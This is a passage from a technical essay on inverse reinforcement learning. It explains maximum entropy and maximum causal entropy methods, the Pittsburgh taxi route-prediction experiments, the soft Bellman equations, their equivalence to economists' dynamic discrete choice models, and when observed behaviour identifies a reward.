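$$L(w)=w\cdot\mu_E-\log Z(w),\qquad \nabla L(w)=\mu_E-\sum_\xi p(\xi)\,\phi(\xi).$$

The second term of the gradient comes from differentiating $\log Z$, which gives the expected features under the model. The gradient is therefore the observed features minus the expected features. The weight on interstate miles falls when the model predicts more of them than were observed, and rises when it predicts fewer.

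In the three-road example, the weight starts at zero. The model's expected distance is then 2 kilometres and the drivers average 1.5, so the gradient is $-0.5$. Adding the gradient to the weight gives $-0.5$, which lowers the expected distance to 1.68. The next step gives a weight of $-0.68$ and an expected distance of 1.58, and the weight then settles towards $-0.83$.

The log-likelihood has no local maxima below the global one, so gradient ascent finds the best weights from any starting point. At the maximum, the gradient is zero and the model's expected feature counts match the demonstrator's. Maximising likelihood within the exponential family and maximising entropy under the constraints are therefore the same problem. Abbeel and Ng's guarantee also holds, so the model has the same expected reward as the demonstrator under any reward that is a weighted sum of these features.

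Sometimes there is no maximum. If every recorded driver took the short road, the average would be 1, and no finite weight could reproduce it, because the model always gives the other roads some probability. The weight would therefore fall without limit. One remedy is to require only approximate matching, which is sensible anyway when the averages come from limited data. Ziebart and colleagues cite a proof that this is equivalent to penalising the absolute size of the weights, as Ng and Russell had done for other reasons.

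### Adding up paths without listing them

The expected features are a sum over all paths, and a driver who has three options at each of 20 junctions has about 3.5 billion paths. Because paths share segments, a computer can compute the sum one junction at a time. Ziebart and colleagues describe the calculation as two passes through the map. The reward is $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, and $s'$ is the place where action $a$ leads from $s$.

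1. The backward pass computes $B(s)$, the sum of $e^{\text{reward}}$ over all paths from $s$ to the goal. It starts with $B(\text{goal})=1$ and uses $B(s)=\sum_a e^{r(s,a)}B(s')$.
2. The forward pass computes $F(s)$, the same sum over all paths from the start to $s$. It starts with $F(\text{start})=1$, and each place adds up $e^{r}F$ over the roads that lead into it.
3. The expected number of times the driver takes action $a$ in $s$ is $D(s,a)=F(s)\,e^{r(s,a)}B(s')\,/\,B(\text{start})$.

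Multiplying each $D(s,a)$ by that action's features and summing the products gives the expected features. On a map with loops, the passes run for a fixed number of rounds, which limits path length.

Ziebart and colleagues give an example with three routes from A to B. Path 3 is direct, while paths 1 and 2 share a road out of A and then split at a fork. Suppose the direct road has a reward of $-2$ and each of the other segments $-1$, so that every route totals $-2$. Then $B(\text{fork})=2e^{-1}$, because two roads lead from the fork to B, and $B(A)=e^{-1}\cdot2e^{-1}+e^{-2}=3e^{-2}$. The driver heads for the fork with probability $2e^{-2}/3e^{-2}=2/3$ and chooses each road there with probability $1/2$, so all three routes have probability $1/3$.

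### Choosing a route or choosing a turn

Bayesian methods usually apply the exponential rule to each action separately, using $Q^*$, the value of taking that action and then continuing optimally. At A, both turns have a value of $-2$, so each has a probability of 0.5. So path 3 has a probability of 0.5, while paths 1 and 2 have 0.25 each, even though all three are equally good. The probabilities are different again for the return trip from B to A.

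Ziebart and colleagues object that the action-by-action model favours paths with few branches, a fault already known as label bias in research on sequence labelling. The model can even make the worst route the most probable. If $\beta=1$ and the direct road's reward drops to $-2.1$, the model gives that road a probability of 0.475 and each of the better routes 0.26. The path model gives the direct road 0.31 and the others 0.34 each. The action-by-action model's weights are also harder to fit, because its likelihood can have several peaks.

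The objection is strong if drivers compare whole routes before leaving, but a driver who decides at each junction, looking only at the best way onward, would follow the action-by-action rule. The path model is also sensitive to how the map is drawn. If the direct road divides halfway along into two parallel carriageways, the map contains four paths instead of three, and the direct road's share rises from one third to one half, although the drivers' situation has hardly changed.

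### Twenty-five taxi drivers

To predict how people drive, Ziebart and colleagues recorded the positions of 25 Yellow Cab drivers around Pittsburgh for 12 weeks, covering over 100,000 miles. To match the noisy GPS readings to roads, they simulated many possible vehicles on the map and favoured those that best fitted the readings. They then split the record at long stops into about 13,000 trips and discarded roughly 30 per cent as too short, too noisy or too full of loops.

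The map had over 300,000 road segments. Twenty-two features described each path: the miles on each type of road, in each speed class and with each number of lanes, and the number of turns of each kind. The same weights applied to every trip, whatever its destination. The team trained on a fifth of the trips and tested on the other 7,403, giving each method the start and destination. They trained the path model on a limited class of reasonably good routes to save time and avoid loops.

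| Method | Distance shared with the real route | Routes at least 90% right | Average log probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fastest route | 72.4% | 43.1% | – |
| Maximum margin planning | 75.3% | 46.6% | – |
| Action by action, most likely route | 77.3% | 50.4% | −7.91 |
| Action by action, cheapest route | 77.7% | 50.8% | – |
| Maximum entropy | 78.8% | 53.0% | −6.85 |

Most of the gain over the fastest route comes from learning costs at all, since the action-by-action model achieves much of it too. Maximum entropy improves shared distance by only about one percentage point over that model's lowest-cost routes, though the difference is statistically significant. Its advantage is clearer in the last column, where it made the real routes nearly three times as probable on average, if the logarithms are natural. One would expect label bias to show up in these probabilities.

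The learned weights are less certain than these predictions. Every mile counts once under road type, once under speed and once under lanes. Adding some amount to the per-mile weight of every road type and subtracting the same amount from that of every speed class leaves every route's total unchanged, so the driving data cannot determine how to divide the weight between road type and speed.

### Turns, routes and destinations

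For their second paper, Ziebart and colleagues asked 21 students which route they would take between familiar places. On the map where the students disagreed most, no more than eight chose the same route under any conditions, and 15 changed their choice with the time of day or the weather. The team therefore added features for time of day, day of the week, accidents, congestion and closures, and gave each road segment its own feature. They penalised large weights to keep the model from memorising the data. This time they trained on 80 per cent of the trips.

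The model predicted 93.2 per cent of turns correctly when it had the destination, or 91.0 per cent without the information about time and traffic. The best of several Markov models, which count what drivers did before at the same junction, predicted 86.2 per cent correctly. For whole routes, the model's predictions shared 82.6 per cent of the distance with the real routes, and 61.0 per cent of them matched for at least 90 per cent of the distance. The figures for the best Markov model were 62.5 and 30.1 per cent. The Markov model had too few examples of most journeys, whereas costs learned in one part of the city apply in another. These scores are higher than in the first paper, but the team changed the features and the amount of training data at the same time, and didn't repeat the comparison with the margin and action-by-action methods.

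Predicting an unknown destination takes one more step, Bayes' rule. If a driver has gone from A to a point $C$, then

$$P(\text{goal}\mid\text{path so far})\ \propto\ P(\text{goal})\,\frac{\sum_{\xi:\,C\to\text{goal}}e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}}{\sum_{\xi:\,A\to\text{goal}}e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}}.$$

The fraction is large for places the driver has approached efficiently. Suppose two equally likely destinations lie 5 kilometres away in opposite directions, and the driver goes 2 kilometres towards one of them. With a weight of $-0.83$ per kilometre, and counting only the shortest routes, the odds are about 28 to 1 that the driver is heading to that destination rather than the other.

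The team tested this on 1,881 trips and measured the distance in kilometres between the predicted and actual destinations. Predestination, an earlier system by John Krumm and Eric Horvitz, also assumes that drivers take efficient routes to their destinations, but it divides the map into squares and doesn't learn what drivers care about.

| Method | After 10% of the trip | After 40% | After 60% | After 90% |
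|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markov model, best version | 9.31 | 7.91 | 7.58 | 6.40 |
| Predestination, best version | 7.74 | 5.17 | 4.46 | 3.69 |
| Maximum entropy, average prediction | 6.70 | 5.01 | 4.70 | 3.32 |

Maximum entropy helps most early in the trip, when a warning about traffic ahead would be most useful. Midway through the trip, Predestination does about as well.

Snoswell, Singh and Ye (2020), in *Revisiting Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, show that the two passes, as given in the first 2008 paper, can miscalculate the expected features. They wrote an exact version that keeps a separate total for each number of steps, and tested both versions on 19,359 taxi trips in Porto. The exact version predicted routes better than a rule that always picks the shortest path, while the 2008 algorithm did far worse than that rule. The Pittsburgh team may have avoided this problem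 by considering only reasonably good routes.

Route prediction has since become a commercial use of inverse reinforcement learning. Google Research's *World scale inverse reinforcement learning in Google Maps* revisits the classic algorithms and describes a new one that increased the share of trips exactly matching the suggested route by a relative 16 to 24 per cent.

The maximum entropy method was first presented in 2007, the same year as the Bayesian method, although it is usually dated to 2008. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey's abstract *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, which has the same title as the later paper, already contained the exponential path model, its gradient and the taxi data. The programme of Peters and Toussaint's workshop, *Robotics Challenges for Machine Learning*, lists it as a poster for 7 December 2007. The abstract cites Abbeel and Ng's feature matching and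 Ratliff and colleagues' margin method but not Ramachandran and Amir's Bayesian method, which suggests that maximum entropy began as a repair to feature matching rather than a successor to the Bayesian approach.

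## Why did the entropy have to be made causal?

The 2008 path model predicts badly when chance intervenes after an action. Road maps hide the problem, because a driver who turns left always ends up on the road to the left. For random dynamics, the 2008 paper multiplied each path's exponentiated reward by the probability of the chance events along it:

$$p(\xi)\ \propto\ e^{w\cdot\phi(\xi)}\prod_t P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t).$$

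In the coin-and-prize problem, let the coin be worth 1, the prize 2 and nothing 0, with a reward weight of 3. The gamble is then worth only 0.2 on average, so "sure" is much the better choice. The formula gives:

| Path | Real chance of the outcome | $e^{3\times\text{value}}$ | Product | Probability in the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sure, coin | 1 | 20.1 | 20.1 | 0.33 |
| Gamble, prize | 0.1 | 403.4 | 40.3 | 0.66 |
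| Gamble, nothing | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.01 |

The model predicts a gamble with probability 0.67 because it assumes that 98 per cent of gambles win, although the real chance is one in ten. Even a demonstrator who saw in advance whether the gamble would pay, and then chose by the same exponential rule, would gamble only 14 per cent of the time. The formula describes an agent who can partly choose whether the gamble pays. An agent who cannot do so has to choose by average reward. The weights are then $e^{3\times0.2}=e^{0.6}$ for the gamble and $e^3$ for the alternative, which gives the gamble a probability of 0.08.

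Fitting the weight to data does not help. Suppose a demonstrator gambles 8 per cent of the time, and the only feature is the total value received, which averages 0.93. The 2008 model matches that average with a weight of 0.92, but only by predicting that the demonstrator gambles 38 per cent of the time and wins 41 per cent of those gambles, which is more often than gambles really win. A learner who followed this policy in the real world would average only 0.70, so feature matching does not guarantee, as it was supposed to, that the learner does as well as the demonstrator.

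Large losses don't deter the modelled agent either. *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Gleave and Toyer, 2022) gives an example simplified from Ziebart's thesis, *Modeling Purposeful Adaptive Behavior with the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (2010). A safe path takes two steps to reach a goal worth 1. A short cut reaches the goal in one step half the time, and otherwise ends in a state worth −100. Since $e^{-100}$ is practically zero, the loss contributes almost nothing to the sum, and the short cut keeps about half the weight it would have if it always reached the goal. If the agent discounts delayed rewards heavily enough, the model favours the short cut.

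### Conditioning only on the past

*Human Behavior Modeling with Maximum Entropy Inverse Optimal Control* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2009) extended the Pittsburgh group's path model to random dynamics. *Modeling Interaction via the Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy* (Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey, 2010) provided the lasting fix by changing which entropy the observer maximises.

Let $A$ stand for the sequence of actions and $S$ for the sequence of states. The ordinary conditional probability of the actions lets each one depend on every state, including states that come later. The causally conditioned probability, written with a double bar, stops at the present:

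$$P(A\mid S)=\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_{0:T},a_{0:t-1}),\qquad P(A\,\|\,S)=\prod_t P(a_t\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t-1}).$$

Here $s_{0:t}$ means all the states from the start up to step $t$. Causal entropy is the uncertainty of the actions under the second kind of conditioning:

$$H(A\,\|\,S)=\mathbb E\big[-\log P(A\,\|\,S)\big]=\sum_t H(a_t\mid s_{0:t},a_{0:t-1}).$$

The coin-and-prize problem shows why the choice of entropy matters. The action can always be inferred from the outcome, so the ordinary conditional entropy is zero for every policy and cannot be used to choose between them. Causal entropy measures the uncertainty about the action before the outcome is known. It is 1 bit for an agent who picks the two actions with equal probability and 0.41 bits for one who gambles 8 per cent of the time.

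The entropy of the whole path has a different defect, because it also counts the randomness of chance events. Gleave and Toyer show that, with the dynamics held fixed, it equals the causal entropy plus the entropy of those events. *An Algorithmic Perspective on Imitation Learning* (2018) calls the second term "bonus entropy". An observer who knew nothing about the demonstrator's preferences and maximised path entropy would predict that the demonstrator chooses a gamble over a coin 58 per cent of the time, merely because the gamble's outcome is harder to predict. Maximising causal entropy gives 50 per cent.

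The idea came from the study of communication. In a 1998 thesis at ETH Zurich, Gerhard Kramer analysed channels with feedback, in which the sender sees what has arrived so far and can adjust the next symbol but cannot see the noise still to come. An agent in an MDP is in the same position, because it chooses each action knowing the states so far but not the ones that will follow. Kramer introduced the double-bar notation, building on James Massey's work on directed information. *On Directed Information and Gambling* (Permuter, Kim and Weissman, 2008) used directed information to calculate how much faster a gambler's money can grow when useful information arrives between bets. *Interpretations of Directed Information in Portfolio Theory, Data Compression, and Hypothesis Testing* (2009) extended the analysis to investment and compression.

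$P(A\,\|\,S)$ is the policy's share of a path's probability, so the observer can vary it and leave the dynamics alone.

### The soft Bellman equations

Ziebart and colleagues look for the policy with the highest causal entropy among those that match the demonstrator's feature expectations. For tasks that last $T$ steps, without discounting, the problem is

$$\max_\pi\ H(A\,\|\,S)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\phi(s_t,a_t)\Big]=\mu_E,\qquad \sum_a\pi_t(a\mid s)=1,$$

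where the known dynamics determine the expectation. Their general version allows actions to depend on the whole history. If the dynamics are Markov and the features add up over steps, the current state and the time are enough.

Gleave and Toyer give a compact derivation for this case. As in the 2008 method, attach a multiplier $w$ to the feature constraint. Writing $r(s,a)=w\cdot\phi(s,a)$, the quantity to maximise is

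$$\mathbb E_\pi\Big[\sum_t\big(r(s_t,a_t)-\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\big)\Big]-w\cdot\mu_E,$$

which is expected reward plus causal entropy, minus a constant. Now set the derivative with respect to each probability $\pi_t(a\mid s)$ to zero, with a further multiplier to keep the probabilities in each state adding up to one. After rearranging,

$$\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=\underbrace{r(s,a)+\mathbb E\Big[\sum_{k>t}\big(r(s_k,a_k)-\log\pi_k(a_k\mid s_k)\big)\,\Big|\,s,a\Big]}_{Q_t(s,a)}\;-\;V_t(s).$$

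$V_t(s)$ collects the terms that don't depend on the action. Since $\pi_t(a\mid s)=e^{Q_t(s,a)-V_t(s)}$ and the probabilities add up to one, $V_t(s)$ must equal $\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)}$.

$Q_t$ still contains a sum over the whole future. Its first future term, together with everything after it, is the expected value of $Q_{t+1}-\log\pi_{t+1}$, and by the formula for the policy this difference is just $V_{t+1}$. The sum therefore collapses into a recursion:

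$$Q_t(s,a)=r(s,a)+\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,V_{t+1}(s'),\qquad V_t(s)=\log\sum_a e^{Q_t(s,a)},$$

with $V_T=0$. These are the soft Bellman equations. They differ from the ordinary Bellman equation only in replacing the maximum over actions with the logarithm of a sum of exponentials, which is always a little higher than the maximum. In the coin-and-prize problem, "sure" has a value of 3 and "gamble" 0.6, so the soft value of the start is $\log(e^3+e^{0.6})=3.09$. For endless tasks with a discount, $V_{t+1}$ gains a factor of $\gamma$, the time subscripts disappear, and repeated application converges to a single solution.

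The 2008 model also has a recursion of this kind, but it softens the average over outcomes as well:

$$Q^{2008}(s,a)=r(s,a)+\log\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,e^{V(s')}.$$

For the gamble, this gives 3.72 instead of 0.6. Ziebart and colleagues describe the modelled agent as incurring a penalty of $\log P(s'\mid s,a)$ to pick the next state it wants. For a one-in-ten prize, the penalty is only 2.3.

*Generalized Maximum Causal Entropy for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2019) notes that both recursions are the same when every action has only one possible outcome. The causal model therefore keeps the 2008 model's main advantage over action-by-action choice with $Q^*$, which is that three equally good routes each get a probability of one third, however they branch. It also keeps that model's sensitivity to duplicate options. Adding a second, identical "gamble" button would raise the predicted rate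 of gambling from 8 to 15 per cent.

### Learning the weights

The learning algorithm again has two passes, but both now use the real dynamics:

1. Start with any weights $w$.
2. Work backwards from the last step to the first, computing $Q_t$, $V_t$ and the policy $\pi_t$.
3. Work forwards to find how often this policy takes each action in each state. With $D_t(s,a)$ for the probability of being in $s$ and taking $a$ at step $t$, the rule is $D_{t+1}(s',a')=\sum_{s,a}D_t(s,a)\,P(s'\mid s,a)\,\pi_{t+1}(a'\mid s')$.
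4. Add up $D_t(s,a)\,\phi(s,a)$ over all steps, states and actions to get the policy's feature expectations $\mu(\pi)$.
5. Move the weights a small step in the direction $\mu_E-\mu(\pi)$ and return to step 2, until the difference is negligible.

Ziebart and colleagues rely on the problem being convex, so that their method finds the best weights from any starting point. Gleave and Toyer call the problem non-convex in general. Both are right, because convexity here depends on the choice of variables. Feature expectations involve products of action probabilities at successive steps, so they are linear in the product $P(A\,\|\,S)$, which Ziebart and colleagues treat as the variable, but not in the separate probabilities.

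As with the 2008 model, these steps also maximise the likelihood of the demonstrator's choices. Gleave and Toyer use this to replace the weighted sum of features with any reward formula that has adjustable parameters, such as a neural network. The maximum entropy argument no longer applies then, but they report that the method still seems to work well.

In a small sample, outcomes can differ from their expected averages by chance. Suppose a demonstrator chooses "sure" 92 times and gambles 8 times, and three of the gambles win. Counting outcomes gives 0.92 coins and 0.03 prizes per attempt, but a policy that gambles 8 per cent of the time wins only 0.008 prizes per attempt on average, so no policy matches both numbers. Counting choices and calculating the expected outcomes from the known dynamics avoids this problem. Ziebart and colleagues therefore require both sides of the feature constraint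 to use the same dynamics.

### A guarantee against the worst case

The 2010 paper gives a second reason for choosing this policy, besides its being the least committed. Imagine that an observer announces a forecast $\pi$, and an adversary then picks the demonstrator's real policy $\tilde\pi$ from all those with the measured feature expectations. For each action the observer loses $-\log\pi(a\mid s)$, which is small if the forecast made the action likely and infinite if it ruled the action out. The maximum causal entropy policy solves

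$$\min_\pi\ \max_{\tilde\pi:\ \mu(\tilde\pi)=\mu_E}\ \mathbb E_{\tilde\pi}\Big[-\sum_t\log\pi_t(a_t\mid s_t)\Big].$$

Ziebart and colleagues obtain this by extending a result of Peter Grünwald and Philip Dawid to information that arrives step by step. The soft Bellman equations provide a short proof. Under the maximum causal entropy policy, the loss at each step is

$$-\log\pi_t(a\mid s)=V_t(s)-r(s,a)-\mathbb E\big[V_{t+1}(s')\mid s,a\big].$$

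Summing this along a path and averaging cancels every $V$ except the first, leaving $V_0(s_0)-w\cdot\mu_E$. This value is the same for every policy the adversary is allowed to pick, so the adversary cannot increase the observer's loss. If the observer announces a different forecast, the adversary can pick the maximum causal entropy policy. The best forecast of a policy is that same policy, so the observer's loss is then at least as large as it would have been with the maximum causal entropy forecast.

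We can check this with the three roads to work, where the average trip is 1.5 kilometres. The maximum entropy forecast loses 1.30 bits per trip whether drivers split evenly between the short and middle roads or three quarters take the short road and the rest take the long one. A forecast of an even split between the short and middle roads would lose only 1 bit per trip in the first case, but its loss in the second would be infinite.

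The 2008 method of summing over possible futures has no such guarantee when outcomes are random, because its recursion doesn't average over outcomes and the terms don't cancel. The guarantee requires correct dynamics and accurate feature averages. It covers only prediction, not whether $w$ is what the demonstrator cares about.

### Helicopters, pursuers and mechanics

The three experiments in the 2010 paper all use simulated demonstrators. In the first, Ziebart and colleagues took a controller that was optimal for hovering a simulated helicopter, added noise to its commands, and recorded five flights of 100 steps each. They learned a quadratic cost from these flights, computed the best controller for it, and scored that controller on the true cost. The learned controller did at least as well as the noisy demonstrator and often better. Maximum margin planning did poorly, because no optimal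 flight under any cost has the same features as the noisy ones.

The improvement comes from removing the policy's random noise. With linear dynamics and a quadratic cost, the maximum causal entropy policy is a linear controller like Kalman's, plus random noise. This noisy policy has the same true cost as the demonstrator, and removing the noise can only lower a quadratic cost.

The second experiment is the only one that compares the causal model with the older model, which sums over futures. Three agents moved around a four-by-four grid. Each had its own chance of success when it tried to move (between 0.2 and 1) and its own liking or dislike for sharing a square with each of the others. This led to some complex behaviour, such as an evader helping its pursuer to corner a more desirable target so as to be spared. The models learned from five runs of 40 steps and then predicted the actions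 in a sixth. Over six such settings, the causal model consistently made better predictions than the older one. Moves failed often here, so the older model's error about luck could have a large effect.

In the third experiment, a simulated mechanic tests and replaces parts of a car that won't start, but cannot see which parts are broken. Causal conditioning suits this case because the mechanic's actions can depend only on the observations so far. The features were cost to the owner, profit for the mechanic, and time. The model predicted the mechanic's next action better than a count of past actions did, even with a tenth of the training data. The mechanic's errors followed a bell curve rather than the model's exponential rule, so the model worked despite at least one wrong assumption about mistakes.

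Ziebart's thesis, dated December 2010, adds studies of human behaviour. It uses the Pittsburgh taxi data and weeks of recorded indoor pedestrian movement, and it predicts play in games with several players and random events. The taxi results cannot show that the causal model is better than its predecessor, because turns on a road map have certain outcomes.

Later work applied the principle to other problems. Ziebart, Bagnell and Dey (2013), in *The Principle of Maximum Causal Entropy for Estimating Interacting Processes*, used it to compute equilibrium strategies in sequential games, and Vazquez-Chanlatte and Seshia applied it to task specifications. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Mean-Field Games with Average Reward* (2026) applies it to populations so large that each agent responds only to the overall distribution of the others.

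### Can the older model be defended?

Snoswell and colleagues argue that researchers gave up on the 2008 model too soon. Its formula for random dynamics originally rested on a heuristic argument, and they supply a proper derivation. Let $q(\xi)$ be the product of the dynamics probabilities along a path, without any action probabilities. The 2008 formula is the solution of

$$\min_p\ \sum_\xi p(\xi)\log\frac{p(\xi)}{q(\xi)}\quad\text{subject to}\quad\sum_\xi p(\xi)\,\phi(\xi)=\mu_E,\quad\sum_\xi p(\xi)=1.$$

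The 2008 model is the distribution over paths that stays closest to the dynamics while matching the features. Here "closest" means having the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another.

The derivation is correct, but the "closest" distribution can still change the odds. In the coin-and-prize problem, the closest distribution that averages 0.93 has 41 per cent of gambles winning, which no policy can produce. If the minimisation must also leave the dynamics unchanged, the ratio $p(\xi)/q(\xi)$ is the product of the action probabilities. The divergence then equals minus the causal entropy, and Snoswell and colleagues' problem becomes the causal one. The constraint is clearly appropriate for an observer who wants to predict an agent with no control over chance.

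The experiments don't settle the matter. They tested the exact algorithm on FrozenLake, a 16-square grid of slippery ice with holes, using 50 demonstrations. Its policies lost 55 in value (summed over the starting squares), compared with 634 for the 2008 algorithm and 597 for an updated version from 2010. The updated version is non-causal, so the comparison shows the benefit of exact calculation but doesn't test the causal model.

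Even an optimal player reaches the goal in only about 82 per cent of games. When Snoswell and colleagues trained on all the games, some error remained however many demonstrations they used, but the error vanished when they kept only the successful games. This fits the suspicion about luck, since a model that treats outcomes as partly chosen will tend to infer from a fall through the ice that the player didn't mind falling. There is less reason to discard the failures with a causal model, which attributes them to the ice.

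The older formula is, however, easier to approximate from samples, because it requires only the total reward of each path, with no recursion through the dynamics. Gleave and Toyer describe Guided Cost Learning, a method for large continuous problems that uses this formula, and warn that the method is well founded only when the dynamics are deterministic.

### The same equations in economics

Economists had the soft Bellman equations more than twenty years earlier. In 1987 John Rust published a model of how the maintenance superintendent of a bus company decided when to replace engines. It became the standard example of a dynamic discrete choice model, which infers preferences from a series of choices among a few options. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) sets out the derivation, which starts from random utility and does not use entropy.

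The agent in this model always makes the best choice. It receives $r(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)$, where $\varepsilon(a)$ is a private reason for or against each action that the agent sees and the observer doesn't. These shocks are independent from one step to the next and follow the Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve. It is a convenient choice because, when the shocks have mean zero and unit scale, the expected value of the best option has a simple formula:

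$$\mathbb E\Big[\max_a\big(Q(s,a)+\varepsilon(a)\big)\Big]=\log\sum_a e^{Q(s,a)}.$$

The right-hand side is the soft value $V(s)$. Action $a$ turns out best with probability $e^{Q(s,a)-V(s)}$, which is the maximum causal entropy policy. In the coin-and-prize problem, the demonstrator gambles whenever the private reasons favour the gamble by more than 2.4, which happens 8 per cent of the time.

Kang states the equivalence as a theorem. With mean-zero, unit-scale Gumbel shocks in one model and an entropy weight of 1 in the other, the same reward and discount produce the same values, policy and distribution of recorded paths. No amount of recorded behaviour can therefore show which account is true, but the difference matters to anyone who acts on the result. A machine that always takes the coin does better than the demonstrator if the demonstrator's gambles were mistakes, but if the demonstrator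 had private reasons for them, the machine gets 3 when the demonstrator was getting 3.09.

Rawat and Rust doubt that people care about the entropy of their own policies. This is a fair objection to describing the demonstrator as someone who maximises reward plus an entropy bonus, as Gleave and Toyer do. It doesn't apply to the 2010 derivation, in which entropy measures the observer's uncertainty. Economists have also used entropy as a penalty on gathering information about the options, which leads to the same exponential rule, but Rawat and Rust point out that this result covers only a single decision.

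The two fields also developed similar algorithms. Rust's nested fixed point method solves the soft Bellman equations in an inner loop and adjusts the reward in an outer one, much like the algorithm of 2010. In 1993 Joseph Hotz and Robert Miller avoided solving the equations again for every candidate reward by first estimating the action probabilities directly from the data. These probabilities determine the entropy part of the future value, and a single set of linear equations gives the features that the agent can expect after each action. Estimating the weights then becomes an ordinary regression, but errors in the estimated probabilities carry over into the weights.

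Recent work draws on both traditions. Karun Adusumilli and Dita Eckardt combined Hotz and Miller's shortcut with temporal difference learning, a reinforcement learning technique that estimates values from observed transitions without a model of the dynamics. *An Empirical Risk Minimization Approach for Offline Inverse RL* (2025) presents one estimator for both kinds of model. *Efficient Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Dynamic Discrete Choice Models* (2025) addresses how to compute valid statistical uncertainty for quantities that depend on the learned reward, without requiring the simple reward formulas of classical econometrics.

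Economists tend to require more of an inferred reward than machine learning researchers do, such as predicting behaviour under a new policy. Rawat and Rust cite a study that inferred Danish car owners' preferences under one of the world's highest taxes on new cars, then used them to predict what people would do if the tax fell. Denmark had little experience of lower rates, so past behaviour alone could not show how people would respond.

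## Do these methods recover the demonstrator's true reward?

Copying a driver requires only a policy, and predicting the driver's next turn on familiar roads requires only good probabilities. Predicting what Danish car buyers would do under a lower tax is harder, because it requires a reward that still yields correct predictions after circumstances change. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2022) makes a similar distinction. A reward learned for imitation need not match the demonstrator's intentions as long as it helps, but matching them is essential when the aim is to find out what somebody wants. Most of the evidence so far, from the driving simulator to the Pittsburgh taxis, concerns copying and prediction.

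### Payments that cancel out

Suppose a designer gives every state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward to

$$r'(s,a,s')=r(s,a,s')+\gamma\Phi(s')-\Phi(s).$$

The agent now earns extra for moving to a state with a higher potential and pays when it moves back. Over a whole path the extra payments cancel almost completely:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\big[\gamma\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=-\Phi(s_0).$$

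The remainder depends only on the starting state, so every policy gains or loses the same amount and the best policy stays the best. Ng, Daishi Harada and Russell described this change, known as potential shaping, in 1999. Designers like it because a well-chosen potential can speed up learning without changing what the agent finally learns. But it makes the true reward harder for an observer to identify, because the original and shaped rewards have the same best policy. The hidden term in the cart's cost function, $2\tau y\dot y$, was an example of potential shaping in continuous time.

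Cao and colleagues worked out how far the ambiguity extends when the demonstrator follows the maximum causal entropy model. Let $\lambda$ be the weight on entropy, which was 1 in the previous section, and let $\pi$ be an observed policy that gives every action some probability. Now choose any function $v$ of the state. Exactly one reward produces the policy $\pi$ and has $v$ as its soft value function:

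$$r(s,a)=\lambda\log\pi(a\mid s)+v(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,v(s').$$

The formula is the soft Bellman policy, $\pi=e^{(Q-V)/\lambda}$, solved for the reward. Counting unknowns gives the same result. With $n$ states and $k$ actions, the reward has $nk$ numbers. The policy determines only $n(k-1)$ of them, because the probabilities in each state add up to one, so $n$ numbers remain free, one for each state.

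In the coin-and-prize problem, take the demonstrator who gambles 8 per cent of the time. One explanation is that a coin is worth 3 and a prize 6. Setting $v$ to zero everywhere gives another, in which the outcomes are worth nothing and the demonstrator simply dislikes pressing the "gamble" button:

| | Reward for "sure" | Reward for "gamble" | Coin | Prize | Gambles if the prize has a 10% chance | 50% chance | 100% chance |
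|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likes coins and prizes | 0 | 0 | 3 | 6 | 8% | 50% | 95% |
| Dislikes gambling | −0.09 | −2.49 | 0 | 0 | 8% | 8% | 8% |

The two rows differ only when the odds change, which is when somebody would want to use the reward. Cao and colleagues connect this to the economist Robert Lucas's warning that people change their decision rules when policy changes, so a pattern fitted under the old policy can fail under the new one.

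### Watching in a second environment

The table also suggests a remedy, which is to watch the same demonstrator at different chances of winning. If the rate of gambling rises from 8 to 50 per cent as the chance of the prize goes from 0.1 to 0.5, the log-odds of gambling rise by 2.4. Dividing this by the 0.4 increase in the chance of the prize implies that the prize is worth 6 more than nothing.

Cao and colleagues prove a general version. Two agents share a reward but have different dynamics ($P$ and $\tilde P$) or different discounts ($\gamma$ and $\tilde\gamma$). Their policies determine the reward up to a constant if the equation

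$$w(s)-\gamma\sum_{s'}P(s'\mid s,a)\,w(s')=\tilde w(s)-\tilde\gamma\sum_{s'}\tilde P(s'\mid s,a)\,\tilde w(s')\quad\text{for all }s,a$$

holds only when $w$ or $\tilde w$ is constant. *Utilizing Prior Solutions for Reward Shaping and Composition in Entropy-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains the condition in terms of shaping. Each side of the equation is the change that some potential makes to the reward in one environment. If a potential in the first environment and another in the second can make the same change, neither agent's behaviour will reveal it.

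Changing the odds of the gamble doesn't meet the condition. "Sure" leads to a coin in both environments, so an observer can move value from the coin to the act of choosing "sure" and still fit all the choices. These two values could be separated only if the safe option sometimes failed too. The environments must also differ enough for the available data. If the chance of the prize had risen only from 0.10 to 0.11, the rate of gambling would have risen from 8.3 to 8.8 per cent, and an error of half a percentage point in either rate could reduce the prize's estimated value to zero or double it.

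One environment can be enough under extra assumptions. A deadline helps, as it did for Yu and Ni's linear systems, provided that the reward doesn't change over time, the observer knows the reward for the final state, and the agent's possible paths are varied enough. Cao and colleagues instead assume that the reward depends only on the state. They show that behaviour then determines the reward up to a constant if the actions are varied enough and the states form a single linked group. Two states are linked directly if the agent can reach either of them in one step from the same state, and indirectly if a chain of such links joins them. The linking condition fails in a building where every door connects a northern room to a southern one. Adding $c$ to the reward of every northern room and subtracting $c/\gamma$ from that of every southern room leaves behaviour unchanged.

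### Keeping every compatible reward

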